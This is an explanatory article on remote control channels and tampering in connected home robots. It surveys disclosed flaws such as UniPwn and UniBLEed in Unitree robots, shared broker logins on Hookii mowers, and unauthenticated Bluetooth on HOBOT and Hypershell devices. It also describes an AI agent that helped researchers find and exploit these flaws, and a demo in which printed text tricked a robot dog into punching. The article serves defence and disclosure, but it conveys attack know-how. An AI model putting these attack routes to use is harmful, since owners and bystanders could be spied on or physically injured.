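# Remote override and tampering in connected home robots

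## What counts as a remote control channel in a home robot?

A remote control channel is any route by which a person or computer not touching a robot can send it commands or software. Nearly all connected home robots accept remote commands, whether from an owner using an app, a technician at the manufacturer logging in to find a fault, or a hired operator steering the robot through a chore it cannot do alone. A connected home robot is a machine that moves around a house or garden, senses its surroundings and exchanges data with other computers. Robot vacuum cleaners are the most familiar kind. Others include lawn mowers, window cleaners, toys, four-legged robots and, more recently, humanoids for housework.

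Each channel is also part of the robot's attack surface, the set of points where an intruder can try to get in. An intruder who succeeds can tamper with the robot, which means changing its behaviour, software or settings without permission. Most makers accept that risk and treat remote control as part of the product, but a few designers leave it out.

### The path of one command

When an owner at work enters "go to the kitchen" in the robot's app, the phone usually sends the request to servers that the maker runs or rents, rather than directly to the robot. iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, rents servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, to run both its app and the robots' side of the system, according to AWS's *iRobot is Enabling the Next Generation of Connected Homes*.

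The server should run two checks on each command. Authentication checks who is sending the command, typically by a password or a login token. Authorisation checks whether that sender may command this particular robot, by looking up which robots belong to the account. Authentication alone is not enough, because everyone who owns the same model has a genuine account. A neighbour with an identical robot would pass authentication, and only authorisation would stop them from driving the robot next door.

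A small server program then sends the command to a message broker, a server that passes messages between robots, apps and the maker. In the smart-home design that AWS recommends, the broker sends the command to the device as an MQTT message. OASIS's *MQTT Version 5.0* (2019), the standard for this protocol, describes a "publish and subscribe" arrangement. A sender publishes a message under a label called a topic, and the broker forwards it to every client that has subscribed to that topic. The robot subscribes to a topic for its own commands and publishes its battery level or position under others. The robot opens the connection from inside the home, so the owner does not have to change the router's settings to let commands in.

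The broker also checks both identity and permission. The iRobot engineer Kehoe (2017) showed in a conference talk that the factory gives each Roomba its own signed certificate, which the robot uses to authenticate itself over an encrypted link. AWS's *Identity and access management* describes a separate policy that sets which topics each device may publish or subscribe to. Because each robot has its own certificate, a thief who extracts the certificate and key from one cannot use them to pose as another.

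The MQTT standard does not require any of this. Its security chapter advises brokers to restrict which topics a client may use and to consider limiting wildcard subscriptions, which match many topics at once. But OASIS marks the chapter as non-normative, and the conformance rules for servers leave it out, so a broker that let every logged-in client read every topic would still comply.

Finally, the message enters the robot's own software. *Connecting robots to AWS IoT Core*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, describes sample programs that carry data between the cloud and ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. Navigation software finds "kitchen" on its map, plans a route and sets the speed of the wheels or legs. The checks at this stage mostly concern furniture, stairs and battery charge, and the sender's identity is usually treated as already settled. The standard describes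 clients of one broker as having "a transitive trust relationship" with any others that may publish on the same topics, so a robot that relies on the broker obeys anyone the broker has wrongly let through.

A phone can also control a robot without going through the maker's server. In *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 507 Android apps for robots, drones and similar devices, and described two modes that coexist in such systems. In cloud mode, commands travel as above. In local mode, the phone connects directly to the robot by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, which cuts delay and works without the internet. But local commands bypass the server's checks, and the app has to hold the credentials, even though anyone can download it and take it apart. The team's scanner flagged 12,975 misuses of cryptography, and manual checks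 of a sample suggested that about 81% were real. This count covers bad patterns in code, including obsolete algorithms, so it is weak evidence of how many robots an intruder could seize.

### The channels

| Channel | Normal user | Range | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared or radio handset | Whoever holds the handset | Line of sight for infrared; house and garden for radio | Movement, from a fixed set of buttons |
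| Bluetooth setup | The owner, on the first day | A room or two | Wi-Fi details, and often which account owns the robot |
| Home Wi-Fi | The household | The home network, including its spill into the street | Movement, camera, settings |
| Cloud commands | The owner, from anywhere | Worldwide | Movement, schedules, maps, settings |
| Support tunnel | The maker's staff | Worldwide | Anything the technician's login permits, up to all files and programs |
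| Firmware update | The maker | Usually worldwide, sometimes only nearby | Everything the software controls |
| Teleoperation | The owner or a hired operator | Worldwide, given a fast connection | Each movement, as it happens |

Several of these channels can carry an override, a command such as stop, steer or shut down that takes precedence over what the robot is doing. Voice is also a remote channel, strictly speaking, because a person can use it without touching the robot.

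A channel can be important even if the robot's owner uses it only once. The Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree, uses Bluetooth for little more than identifying itself to the phone and receiving the Wi-Fi details. A separate, faster link then carries video, sensor readings and motion commands. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) points out that the later links depend on trust established during the brief Bluetooth exchange. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that a flaw in the same setup step on Unitree's G1 humanoid gave anyone in Bluetooth range root access, meaning full administrative control of the robot's computer.

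A support tunnel lets the maker's staff connect to a robot's computer over the internet. Yarbo, which makes robots for yard work, had one in its machines. If the technician's login has root access, the technician can reach everything on the robot through the tunnel. The tunnel is a back door if the owner was never told about it or cannot close it.

Firmware is the software installed on the robot that runs its hardware. Makers replace it routinely, often across a whole fleet (all the robots of a model or maker that use the same servers), and buyers generally want them to. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the announcement of a humanoid for housework called NEO, promises that the robot will gain abilities with every update. Makers usually protect this process with signed updates, which means the robot accepts new firmware only if it carries the maker's cryptographic signature.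 AWS recommends that the device also check its software at start-up and refuse it if even one bit has been altered.

In teleoperation, a person elsewhere moves the robot and sees through its cameras. The owner of a NEO, a home robot made by 1X, can pilot it from anywhere with the app and a virtual-reality headset, according to 1X's *NEO* product page, or book a 1X employee to guide it through a chore it has not learned. In an early trial by a Wall Street Journal reporter, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously (Fortune, 2025). 1X now describes autonomy as the default. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* explains that staff take over only on request, and the robot's ears glow blue when an operator has permission. Switching off the home router may not cut off remote access, because NEO has 5G as well as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth.

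### Watching, commanding and reprogramming

People use "remote control" to mean three different powers. Watching means receiving the robot's camera images, audio and maps. Commanding means making the robot do something its software already allows. Reprogramming means changing what the software allows.

A robot can secure one control channel and leave another open. The Rovio, a camera on wheels that went on sale in 2008, required a valid login to move, but its video stream needed no password even when the owner had set one. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a later paper on consumer robots with the same main title as the G1 study, reports a more serious flaw in a robot from HOBOT, a company best known for window cleaners. The robot's update service accepted new firmware without authenticating the sender or checking a signature. The paper rates this flaw 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

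Reprogramming is the most serious of these powers because it can give an intruder the others. New firmware can stream the camera, disable the owner's stop button or skip the login check, and it can remain after the intruder has gone. But a command can only do what the robot's existing software allows, within any speed limits and obstacle checks the maker built in.

That limit holds only while the software has no serious mistakes. In *Vacuums in the Cloud*, Ullrich, Classen and colleagues (2019) studied Neato and Vorwerk vacuum cleaners whose makers had taken security seriously, giving each device secret keys and protecting its start-up process. The team still found weaknesses in how the robots generated their keys, along with a buffer overflow, in which over-long input spills into memory used for something else. Together, these flaws gave an attacker complete control of the robot, both over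 the local network and through the cloud. The makers strengthened their defences after the team reported the flaws. The list of commands in a robot's app is therefore a minimum estimate of what each channel can do.

### What a robot adds to a camera

An intruder who controls a home robot can move its camera into the bedroom, whereas a connected camera shows only one room from one angle. The intruder can also make the robot push, lift and drop things, which is why Li and colleagues treat a compromised control app as a physical danger as well as a data leak.

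Home robots vary enormously in how much force they can exert. A small vacuum cleaner can trip somebody or drag a cable. By 1X's figures, NEO weighs about 30 kg, can lift about 70 kg and carry 25 kg, and can move its hands at up to 8 metres a second. 1X gives it a soft body, covered joints and low-energy drives, which should reduce the harm from an accidental bump. These features offer much less protection when someone has directed the robot to pick up a pan or open the front door. Jang and colleagues list opening doors for guests among the functions NEO will have on its first day.

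A robot's reach matters as much as its strength, because a moving machine can bring together things that a household keeps apart. *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (Denning, Matuszek and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of embers from a fireplace and flammable curtains. Even a weak robot could nudge a vase down the stairs.

### The 2009 household robot study

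Denning and four colleagues, most of them at the University of Washington, made that point after testing three toys bought by October 2008. The Rovio, sold to adults for about $350, was a camera on wheels. The Spykee, about $300, was a rolling "spy" robot for children, also with a camera and microphone. Owners could drive either over the robot's own Wi-Fi, the home network or the internet, though remote use of the Rovio meant reconfiguring the router. The RoboSapien V2, about $250, was a walking toy with gripping hands and an infrared handset.

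The Rovio sent its login details and video without encryption in every mode. The Spykee did the same when its user was at home. For remote users, it set up an encrypted session but didn't verify who was at the other end, and the team showed that a computer placed between the user and the robot could collect the login and the video. The researchers found no way to drive either robot without a valid login, but this offered limited protection because they could capture logins. The RoboSapien had no login, so anyone with a line of sight and a shop-bought handset could control it.

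The Spykee and the Rovio gave the household little warning that someone had logged in. The Spykee chimed at login, but an intruder could turn down its speaker right afterwards. The Rovio made no sound and gave only a minimal visual cue.

The team also tested what the RoboSapien could do with its hands. It could reach about 50 centimetres above the floor and lift 250 grams. It gripped a doorknob but could not open the door, and it failed to light a match, but it could pick up a set of keys. The RoboSapien could not transmit pictures and the Rovio had no hands, so the researchers used them together. They controlled the RoboSapien from a distance through an infrared repeater while watching through a compromised Rovio, and got it to hold the keys up to the Rovio's camera. Earlier work had shown that a photograph can be enough to copy a key, though the team did not make a copy. The infrared handset's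 short range gave little protection once a repeater was in the room.

The study is weak evidence about robots in general. Denning and colleagues tested one Rovio and one Spykee, each with a single firmware version, and conceded that a well-secured home network would have defeated most of the attacks. They argued, however, that many households set up their networks badly and that a neighbour has plenty of time to try an attack. They did not test subtler attacks, such as buffer overflows, because the simple ones had already worked.

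The more durable result is a list of fourteen design questions. Nine describe the robot and its setting:

- its intended function
- how mobile it is
- its actuators (the parts that move things)
- its sensors
- its communication protocols
- its intended users
- the place where it will work
- the other people and animals there
- the process by which the maker develops it, including whether an upgrade could disable security features

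The other five questions are about harm. They cover whether the robot could expose private life, damage property or let a burglar in, injure someone, or cause emotional distress, and whether an attacker could combine it with other devices, as in the experiment with the keys. Most of the fourteen questions would make sense to someone who knew nothing about networks, because they start from what the robot could do if an attacker controlled it.

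The university's press release, *Household robots do not protect users' security and privacy, researchers say* (2009), advised people who already owned such robots to encrypt their home Wi-Fi and turn off internet access to the robot's controls. A Rovio owner could do that and still drive the robot around the house. If a robot's app works only through the maker's cloud, turning off internet access would also disable the app.

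## Why would a designer leave remote control out?

Designers leave remote control out mainly for security, because an intruder cannot take over a channel that the robot does not have. In 2009, the University of Washington advised households to turn off internet access to a robot's controls. A designer can make that decision for them by never building the channel, but few makers of connected robots do this. Designers worried about intruders more often keep the channel and limit what it can access.

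A designer might leave remote control out because nobody can capture a channel that doesn't exist. Any channel for authorised people needs keys, and keys leak. An override takes precedence over the robot's own safeguards, so a thief who steals it can overrule them too. Because thousands of robots share one design, a single theft can affect all of them. How far each of these claims holds depends on the robot.

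### Removing a channel

An intruder cannot take over a remote-control channel that doesn't exist, but may still be able to use the robot's other channels. The HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner, has no internet connection of its own. It connects to the owner's phone by Bluetooth, and the phone's app exchanges data with the cloud. When Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, tested it for the 2026 study *Cybersecurity AI*, the robot accepted a Bluetooth connection from any device in range, without pairing. The team got 16 commands to work, including ones for the motors, the water spray and a factory reset. An intruder would have to be within about 70 metres, according to the radio module's data sheet, but would not need a password.

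A remote connection can also stay open when the owner thinks it is closed. The lawn mower in the study, the Hookii Neomow, had a 4G modem as well as Wi-Fi, so unplugging the home router would not have disconnected it. The team found no documented way for an owner to switch the modem off. A designer who leaves the modem out gives stronger protection than an "off" setting would, because an intruder who controls the software can change a setting.

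Some attacks do not need a conventional remote channel. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a 2026 demonstration in Taiwan by VicOne, a car and robot security company. Its researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart sign when its camera saw a picture of a smiling woman, and to take up a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. They then put a flyer with large, bold words about combat in front of the woman's picture, and the dog threw punches instead. VicOne's chief executive concluded that switching off the remote control does not by itself make a robot safe. This was a staged demonstration on a robot that VicOne had trained to fight, so it is weak evidence of how easily a flyer would disrupt a product on sale. But if a robot acts on any text it sees, its camera is also a remote channel, which its designer may have overlooked.

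### Keys for authorised people

The keys to a remote channel may be passwords, certificates or signing keys. A well-known argument that such keys will leak comes from a dispute about police access to encrypted data. American and British leaders had called for technology companies to guarantee that access. In *Keys under doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), fifteen specialists in computing or security, argued that nobody could build a system that did this without creating serious risks for everyone else.

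Part of their case was that police access would require companies to keep keys that they should delete as good practice. Many messaging systems now use forward secrecy, negotiating a new key for each exchange and then destroying it, so a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. Guaranteed access requires a long-lived key, and whoever steals that key can read everything it ever protected. The access system would also add complexity, and each new feature can interact with others to create flaws.

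The stored keys would become a concentrated target, which is the point that matters most for robots. Security engineers normally protect a very valuable key by keeping it offline or splitting it so that no one person can use it. Abelson and colleagues argued that the police wanted access too quickly for either precaution to be practical. They also warned that an employee with legitimate access to a key could still misuse or leak it.

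They cited several cases. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister, through a lawful wiretap interface built into a Vodafone Greece telephone switch. When the US National Security Agency examined switches designed to allow legal wiretapping, it found security problems in every one submitted. In 2011, thieves took the secret values behind the login tokens of RSA, a security company. The malicious programs Stuxnet and Duqu 2 relied on code-signing keys issued to legitimate companies. A home robot that checks for signed updates will likewise accept an intruder's firmware if the intruder has the maker's signing key.

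The paper is about reading data rather than moving machines, but one technical passage connects the two. In authenticated encryption, the same temporary key keeps a message secret and shows that nobody has forged it, so a third party who receives that key can write false messages as well as read real ones. In a robot's control channel, a false message could be a command to move.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The police wanted secret access that would work for thousands of agencies, in many countries and across millions of products. A robot maker's access is for one company, which can tell owners about the access, record each use and let owners turn it off.

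A maker signs new firmware only occasionally, so it can keep the signing key offline and require two people to use it. A support tunnel has to work while a customer is waiting, so staff need ready access to its keys. The risk of leaked keys is therefore a stronger argument against support tunnels than against signed updates, although a stolen signing key could do more damage.

The robots in *Cybersecurity AI* failed in much simpler ways. Hookii gave every mower the same login for its message broker and stored it in readable form. HOBOT put the login for its cloud service inside its phone app. Hypershell, which makes the exoskeleton, exposed the password to a company mailbox in memory snapshots from its software. The team retrieved the latest 20 of an estimated 3,300 support emails in that mailbox.

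Competent engineering would have prevented all of this, so these cases show that some makers handle keys badly, not that all of them must. The RSA theft is better evidence for the stronger claim, because protecting secrets was RSA's business. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will concentrate on the credentials, cloud services and update channels that control robots.

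### What a stolen override can do

In the police case, Abelson and colleagues wrote that "an attacker who gained access to these keys would enjoy the same privilege". The same is true of an override, but what an attacker could do with it depends on the design. If the override can only stop the robot, an attacker can only use it to do that. A technician's login with root access is far more dangerous, because an attacker can use it to switch off the robot's obstacle checks.

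Even a stop command can cause harm. The HOBOT S7 Pro holds itself to the glass by suction, and *Cybersecurity AI* warns that an intruder could turn off the suction motors while the robot is on a window. The Hypershell X exoskeleton is strapped to its user and has two motors that assist walking. Any Bluetooth device in range could connect to it, and the team found no further checks on the sender after that. They counted 177 commands in its control protocol, including some for the motors. They also noticed a possible arithmetic error in the app's code that might reverse a motor setting, but did not confirm it with a working test.

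One response is to put a safeguard where no remote command can reach it. In a 2022 interview with TED, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, suggested giving Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, a chip that nobody could update over the air. The chip would have a stop function that worked for anyone who told the robot to stop.

Such a chip would prevent an intruder from reprogramming that one function but would leave every other remote channel in place. It would also need direct control over the motors' power, because a tampered main computer could ignore a stop command. The drawback is that Tesla could not fix a mistake in the chip remotely either. Musk's remark is not evidence that Tesla has built the chip, so it is safer to treat the chip as a proposal.

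### One design, thousands of robots

An attacker who learns to break into one connected robot may be able to control others of the same model without visiting each house. *Cybersecurity AI* describes a Hookii mower whose maintenance service gave root access, without a login, to anyone on the same local network. Inside the mower, the researchers found the broker login that all the mowers shared. The broker's management page still had its factory-set password. From there, the researchers could list 267 connected mowers, and they confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

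The mower in the study reported its position every 30 seconds without encryption and had stored a detailed 3D map of the property. The broker's records also showed that an outside computer had been connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. The study does not establish whose computer it was. It may have belonged to an intruder or to somebody working for Hookii.

Even with a shared design, separate credentials like the Roomba's, with limits that the broker enforced, would have confined an intruder to one mower. Removing the remote channels would also have confined the damage, because the intruder would have had to go from garden to garden.

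But a central connection makes repairs much easier. In July 2026, SharkNinja fixed a flaw that had let one Shark vacuum cleaner send commands to others. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), the company made the fix on its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything. A maker whose robots accept no remote updates would have to ask owners to plug something in or send the machine back.

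### Designs that restrict remote control

Matic, a Californian company that makes a robot vacuum cleaner, keeps remote access as an option but restricts it. Matic (2026) explained the design days after news that one man's login had given him access to about 7,000 DJI vacuum cleaners. When the phone and the Matic robot are on the same Wi-Fi network, they connect directly, without using the internet. An owner who is away from home can connect through a relay server. Each connection uses a key that works with only one robot, and the phone and robot encrypt their data so the relay cannot read it. Matic says camera images, sound and detailed floor plans stay on the robot, and that owners choose whether to share diagnostic data.

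This design addresses two of the problems above, because a stolen login gives access to only one robot instead of a fleet, and a thief who breaks into the company's servers finds no store of readable video. The remote channel still exists, however. Matic's account is also marketing. The company calls a failure like DJI's "impossible" in its system, then concedes that no system is immune to bugs.

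Matic has published the code of its connection system, so outsiders can look for mistakes in it. This helps, but published code does not prove what software a particular robot is running. Matic does not explain in the same account how it delivers or signs firmware updates, and anyone who could replace the firmware could undo the other protections. Its argument is mostly about who can watch through the robot, and much less about who can command or reprogram it.

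Few designers leave out remote control, and even Matic, which markets its robot as private, offers remote access from anywhere. Some cheap vacuum cleaners have only buttons and an infrared handset, but their makers may well have left out Wi-Fi to save money. Any figure for the percentage of robots without remote control would be a guess, partly because makers have little reason to list what they left out. A maker can also change its policy after the sale, as Yarbo did when it reversed its position on its own access to its robots.

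### What the December 2026 flaw database shows

If intruders mostly needed to handle a robot to attack it, removing remote channels would achieve little. A new database suggests that they seldom do. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched it on 2 December 2026 to collect publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports these figures from the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November:

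| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All assessed records: attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| All assessed records: attacker must touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robot records: attackable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records: possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

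The first two rows fall 229 records short of the total. Those records are presumably flaws that an attacker can use only after getting some access to the device's software, which the standard severity scale treats as a separate category. The 79% figure covers far more than robots, since only 255 of the records are specific to them, and those are not limited to household models.

Removing a remote channel protects a robot from flaws in that channel even if the maker never repairs them, so the low rate of confirmed fixes is also relevant. The equivalent figure for AI software was 90%. But a maker may have repaired a flaw without announcing it, so a record without a confirmed fix doesn't necessarily describe a flaw that still exists. The safety figure is the group's own judgement about what could happen, and does not count attacks or injuries.

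Published flaws are a skewed sample. Researchers test the robots they can afford, and may prefer famous brands. A maker that pays for reports and publishes its repairs will collect more records than one that ignores researchers, even if its robots are safer. Flaws that attackers can exploit from a distance attract more attention and usually score higher for severity, so researchers have more reason to look for them. Many would not bother to report that someone with a screwdriver can tamper with a robot, which probably explains part of the tiny number in the second row. A count of records also doesn't show how many homes are at risk, since one record might concern a million vacuum cleaners and another a machine that hardly anyone owns.

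Some flaws never get a number in CVE, the main international catalogue of security flaws. *Cybersecurity AI* explains why no CVE entries were requested for any of its findings. It argues that the system does little to get products repaired, and notes that in 2024 the US database that analyses CVE entries left 93.4% of new ones unexamined for months. A database that relied on CVE entries would therefore contain none of the flaws from that study.

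VicOne, the company behind the robot dog demonstration, helped to build the new database. According to CTFtime, a website that lists hacking contests, the researchers behind VicOne's robot laboratory also organise the community's Robotic Hacking Village. The Robot Report describes a robot-hacking exercise that the company ran at the 2026 DEF CON conference. VicOne gains customers if robot makers worry about security, which is a reason for some caution about what it chooses to emphasise, but not for dismissing the counts.

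### Finding flaws with an AI tool

Robots have had some accidental protection because attacking them required an understanding of robot software, radio links and motor controllers that few people had. If AI tools can supply that knowledge, a poorly defended remote-control channel becomes riskier even if the robot doesn't change, and the case for leaving the channel out gets stronger. In an article published by the security company IOActive (2026), a contributor to the study *Cybersecurity AI* wrote that this barrier "no longer exists". The study, published in March 2026, supports a narrower claim.

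The team gave CAI, an AI agent that Alias Robotics developed, only the name of each product. CAI then looked for the robot's network and wireless connections, tested them for weaknesses, and helped build working attacks where feasible. Human operators stayed involved throughout, guiding the work and intervening for safety when tests reached the makers' cloud servers.

| Robot | Type | Flaws reported | Main problems |
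|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow | Lawn mower | 9 | Open root access on the local network; one broker login for the whole fleet |
| Hypershell X | Powered exoskeleton | 12 | Commands accepted from any Bluetooth device in range; unsigned updates; exposed company passwords |
| HOBOT S7 Pro | Window cleaner | 17 | Commands and firmware accepted without authentication; cloud login inside the app |

The researchers rated 30 of the 38 flaws critical or high. The total of 38 is somewhat generous. Two are failures to meet data protection rules and have no severity score. The researchers found another two by reading code and did not build working attacks for them. They inferred one from a chip's usual default settings, and they saw another only once and could not reproduce it. Some entries also overlap, including two about the mower's unencrypted messages. But the serious findings, such as root access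 without a login, do not depend on how the rest are counted.

The claim about speed is weaker. The study estimates that CAI took about 7 hours in total, against 33 hours for human experts, and says that CAI made assessments three to five times faster across the robots. It acknowledges that the times are approximate and were not controlled measurements. CAI's times cover the validation of most of the flaws, not all. The study also says that finding these flaws used to take months of specialised research, which is hard to reconcile with its estimate of 33 hours. An outside team examined the Hypershell X without CAI and got similar results in about 5 hours.

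The authors also have an interest in the result. Alias Robotics makes both CAI and a defence product for robots called the Robot Immune System. The paper presents CAI as evidence of a new threat and calls for developing products like the Robot Immune System in response. A European Union grant for a project named after that product paid for part of the research. The paper declares the grant and lists several limits, including that three robots cannot represent the whole market.

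The study's operators worked with security professionals, who could recognise a promising lead and knew when to stop. Showing that anyone with an AI tool can now break into a robot would require a trial with untrained people, which the study did not include.

The general direction is still credible, because AI tools also find flaws in software unrelated to robots. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that on 2 December 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic showed that its Claude models had found 11 of 21 known past bugs when pointed at the code with no hints.

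*Cybersecurity AI* recommends that makers use the same tools to find flaws before they sell a robot. This helps only if the makers act on what they find. The researchers tried to report their findings to all three companies before publishing, and Hypershell replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports or external security research submissions".

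## How can someone nearby take over a robot by radio?

Someone nearby can take over a robot by radio if the robot doesn't properly check who is sending it commands. The attacker doesn't need the owner's password or access to the home Wi-Fi. The Bluetooth link used to set up a new robot and the handheld remote are the two channels most exposed to this attack.

Most of the public evidence concerns one company, Unitree. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum in *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. The amount of evidence therefore doesn't show that Unitree's robots are the least secure.

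### The setup problem

A new robot needs the network's name and password to join the home Wi-Fi. Few robots have a keyboard, so the owner's phone usually sends these details over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range, low-power form of Bluetooth. The robot has no record of its owner or the owner's phone yet, so it has to accept a message from an unfamiliar device, and it cannot easily distinguish the owner's phone from one in the flat next door. A maker can address this by requiring something a neighbour cannot do, such as pressing a button on the robot.

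An open setup channel should let a stranger do no more than change the Wi-Fi settings, but it can give them full control of the robot if the manufacturer also makes common mistakes. One is putting the same secret key in every unit, so that a key taken from one robot works on all the others. Another is using an identity check that anyone with the shared key can pass.

The most damaging mistake is command injection, in which software treats text from a user as a command. During setup, a robot may insert the network name and password into a command that its operating system runs. Unless the software filters this text, an attacker can enter a command in place of the password. That command will run with root access if the setup program has it.

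### UniPwn, September 2025

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack that exploited all of these mistakes together. It worked on Unitree's four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and on its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public attack on a commercial humanoid.

Unitree had encrypted the Bluetooth messages, but every robot used the same keys, and Makris had posted them online in July. The identity check was a fixed word, also the same on every robot. After passing it, an attacker could put commands in the Wi-Fi fields, and the robot ran them with root access when it next tried to connect.

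The flaws received four entries in the CVE catalogue. AHA!, a hacker group in Austin, Texas, explains in its entry, *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), that a proper identity check alone would have kept strangers out, but any authorised user could still have gained root access through the Wi-Fi fields.

The published demonstration only rebooted the robot. Makris warned that an attacker could instead hide a program in the robot's start-up routine, where it could copy data and block new firmware, which is how an owner would usually remove the program.

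UniPwn was also wormable, meaning it could spread from robot to robot without human help. An infected robot could find other Unitree robots by Bluetooth and attack them with the same keys, without needing the internet. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the firmware of all Unitree models comes from one codebase, so a robot dog could infect a humanoid. AHA! described how an attacker could take over one robot and walk it towards others.

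Nobody has reported such an outbreak, and TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautions that real spread would depend on how owners configure, update and use their robots. But robot-to-robot infection has worked in a controlled test. At GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai, the security company Darknavy hijacked a humanoid robot and used its short-range wireless to attack a second robot that was not connected to any network. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports that the second robot was hijacked within minutes.

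Unitree handled the UniPwn report badly. The researchers first contacted the company on 14 May 2025. On 20 July it indicated that a fix might take years, and later that month it stopped replying. Nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would soon send them to users. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates still did not fix the command-injection flaw.

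*Cybersecurity AI*, a 2025 study of the G1 that Makris and Finisterre co-wrote with Mayoral-Vilches, nevertheless describes the robot's security design as the most mature its authors had seen in commercial robotics. Its comparison table lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, although the same paper reports keys shared by every unit. The praise probably reflects weak security in the other robots they had tested more than strong security in the G1.

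### UniBLEed, August 2026

On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an attack on the EDU version of the G1 humanoid robot. He had spent about three months on the robot, which costs around $20,000.

Unitree no longer used one key for every robot. Each G1 EDU had its own, which a phone needed to change the Wi-Fi settings. A nearby device could request this key from the robot without pairing (in which two Bluetooth devices agree on their own keys), but the robot encrypted it so that only Unitree's servers could read it. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's view that this arrangement was safe in theory.

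The weakness was in Unitree's cloud service, which checked that a request came from someone logged in to a Unitree account but not that the account owned the robot. Anyone with a free account could stand near a stranger's G1 EDU, collect its encrypted key and have Unitree's server decrypt it.

The key let the attacker change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and make it join a network the attacker controlled. A buffer overflow in the Bluetooth software then gave root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. Laflamme made the overflow reliable using a separate flaw, which an attacker could also use on its own over the local network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the Spanish cybersecurity agency's record of the Bluetooth flaw, lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected.

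Laflamme warned that an intruder with root access could spy through the cameras and microphones or turn off collision detection on a robot weighing about 40 kg. Nobody has reported such an attack on a customer's robot.

Unitree added the missing ownership check to its servers in July 2026, before Laflamme published. This blocked the attack as demonstrated but did not repair the robots. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the route remained open to anyone whose account was linked to the target robot or who already had its key. Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that this version should block the whole chain, though Laflamme has not checked it.

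Laflamme also called UniBLEed wormable, but tested its spread on only two robots in one room. Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) describes it as spreading from robot to robot "indefinitely", which is an extrapolation from that test. Each new infection required another key from Unitree's cloud, so the July fix stopped the method of spreading that Laflamme had demonstrated. Unitree could not have stopped UniPwn that way, because an infected robot already had everything it needed to attack the next one.

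### What improved and what recurred

| | UniPwn | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|
| Robots affected | Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | G1 EDU; other models unconfirmed |
| Secret key | The same in every robot | Different in each robot, but available to any account holder |
| Main route to root access | Commands in the Wi-Fi fields | Buffer overflow in the Bluetooth software |
| Internet needed to infect another robot | No | Yes, to obtain its key |
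| Unitree's response | Stopped replying after about two months | Fixed the servers about two months after the report |

Unitree has improved most clearly in how it treats people who report flaws. It opened a security response centre in November 2025, and Laflamme, who received $5,000 for the two G1 EDU flaws, said working with the company was close to ideal. Separate keys were also an improvement.

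But a year after UniPwn, Unitree's Wi-Fi setup code still didn't safely handle text sent in the password field. In UniBLEed, an over-long password caused the robot to copy the attacker's text into a settings file without filtering it, which let the attacker make the robot join another network.

Similar flaws appeared in the Go2. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reports that the video maker Benn Jordan could run commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password field. The article gives no firmware version, so he may have used the UniPwn flaw on a robot without the latest updates. In October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another command-injection flaw in the Go2, with a severity rating of 9.4 out of 10 and no known attacks.

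*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two more ways that Laflamme and a colleague found to run their own code on the Go2. The first used the messaging system that connects the robot's internal programs. On some firmware versions, another device on the network could send a program through this system, and the robot would run it as root without requiring a login. The second used the ready-made actions that owners can choose in the phone app. Someone who altered the app's stored copy of an action could add code that the robot would run.

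Unitree answered their first email within a day and released patches in February 2026. But it told them it would probably leave the first flaw in the EDU version because of "the nature and requirements of that offering". Buyers of that version presumably want to send the robot their own programs, so closing the channel would remove a feature they paid for.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*, another weakness reported that month, attackers can obtain the key that protects Unitree's firmware updates, so they could alter an update. The flaw affects all of the company's current models. It also makes the other fixes less secure, because they arrive as firmware updates.

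### Handheld remotes

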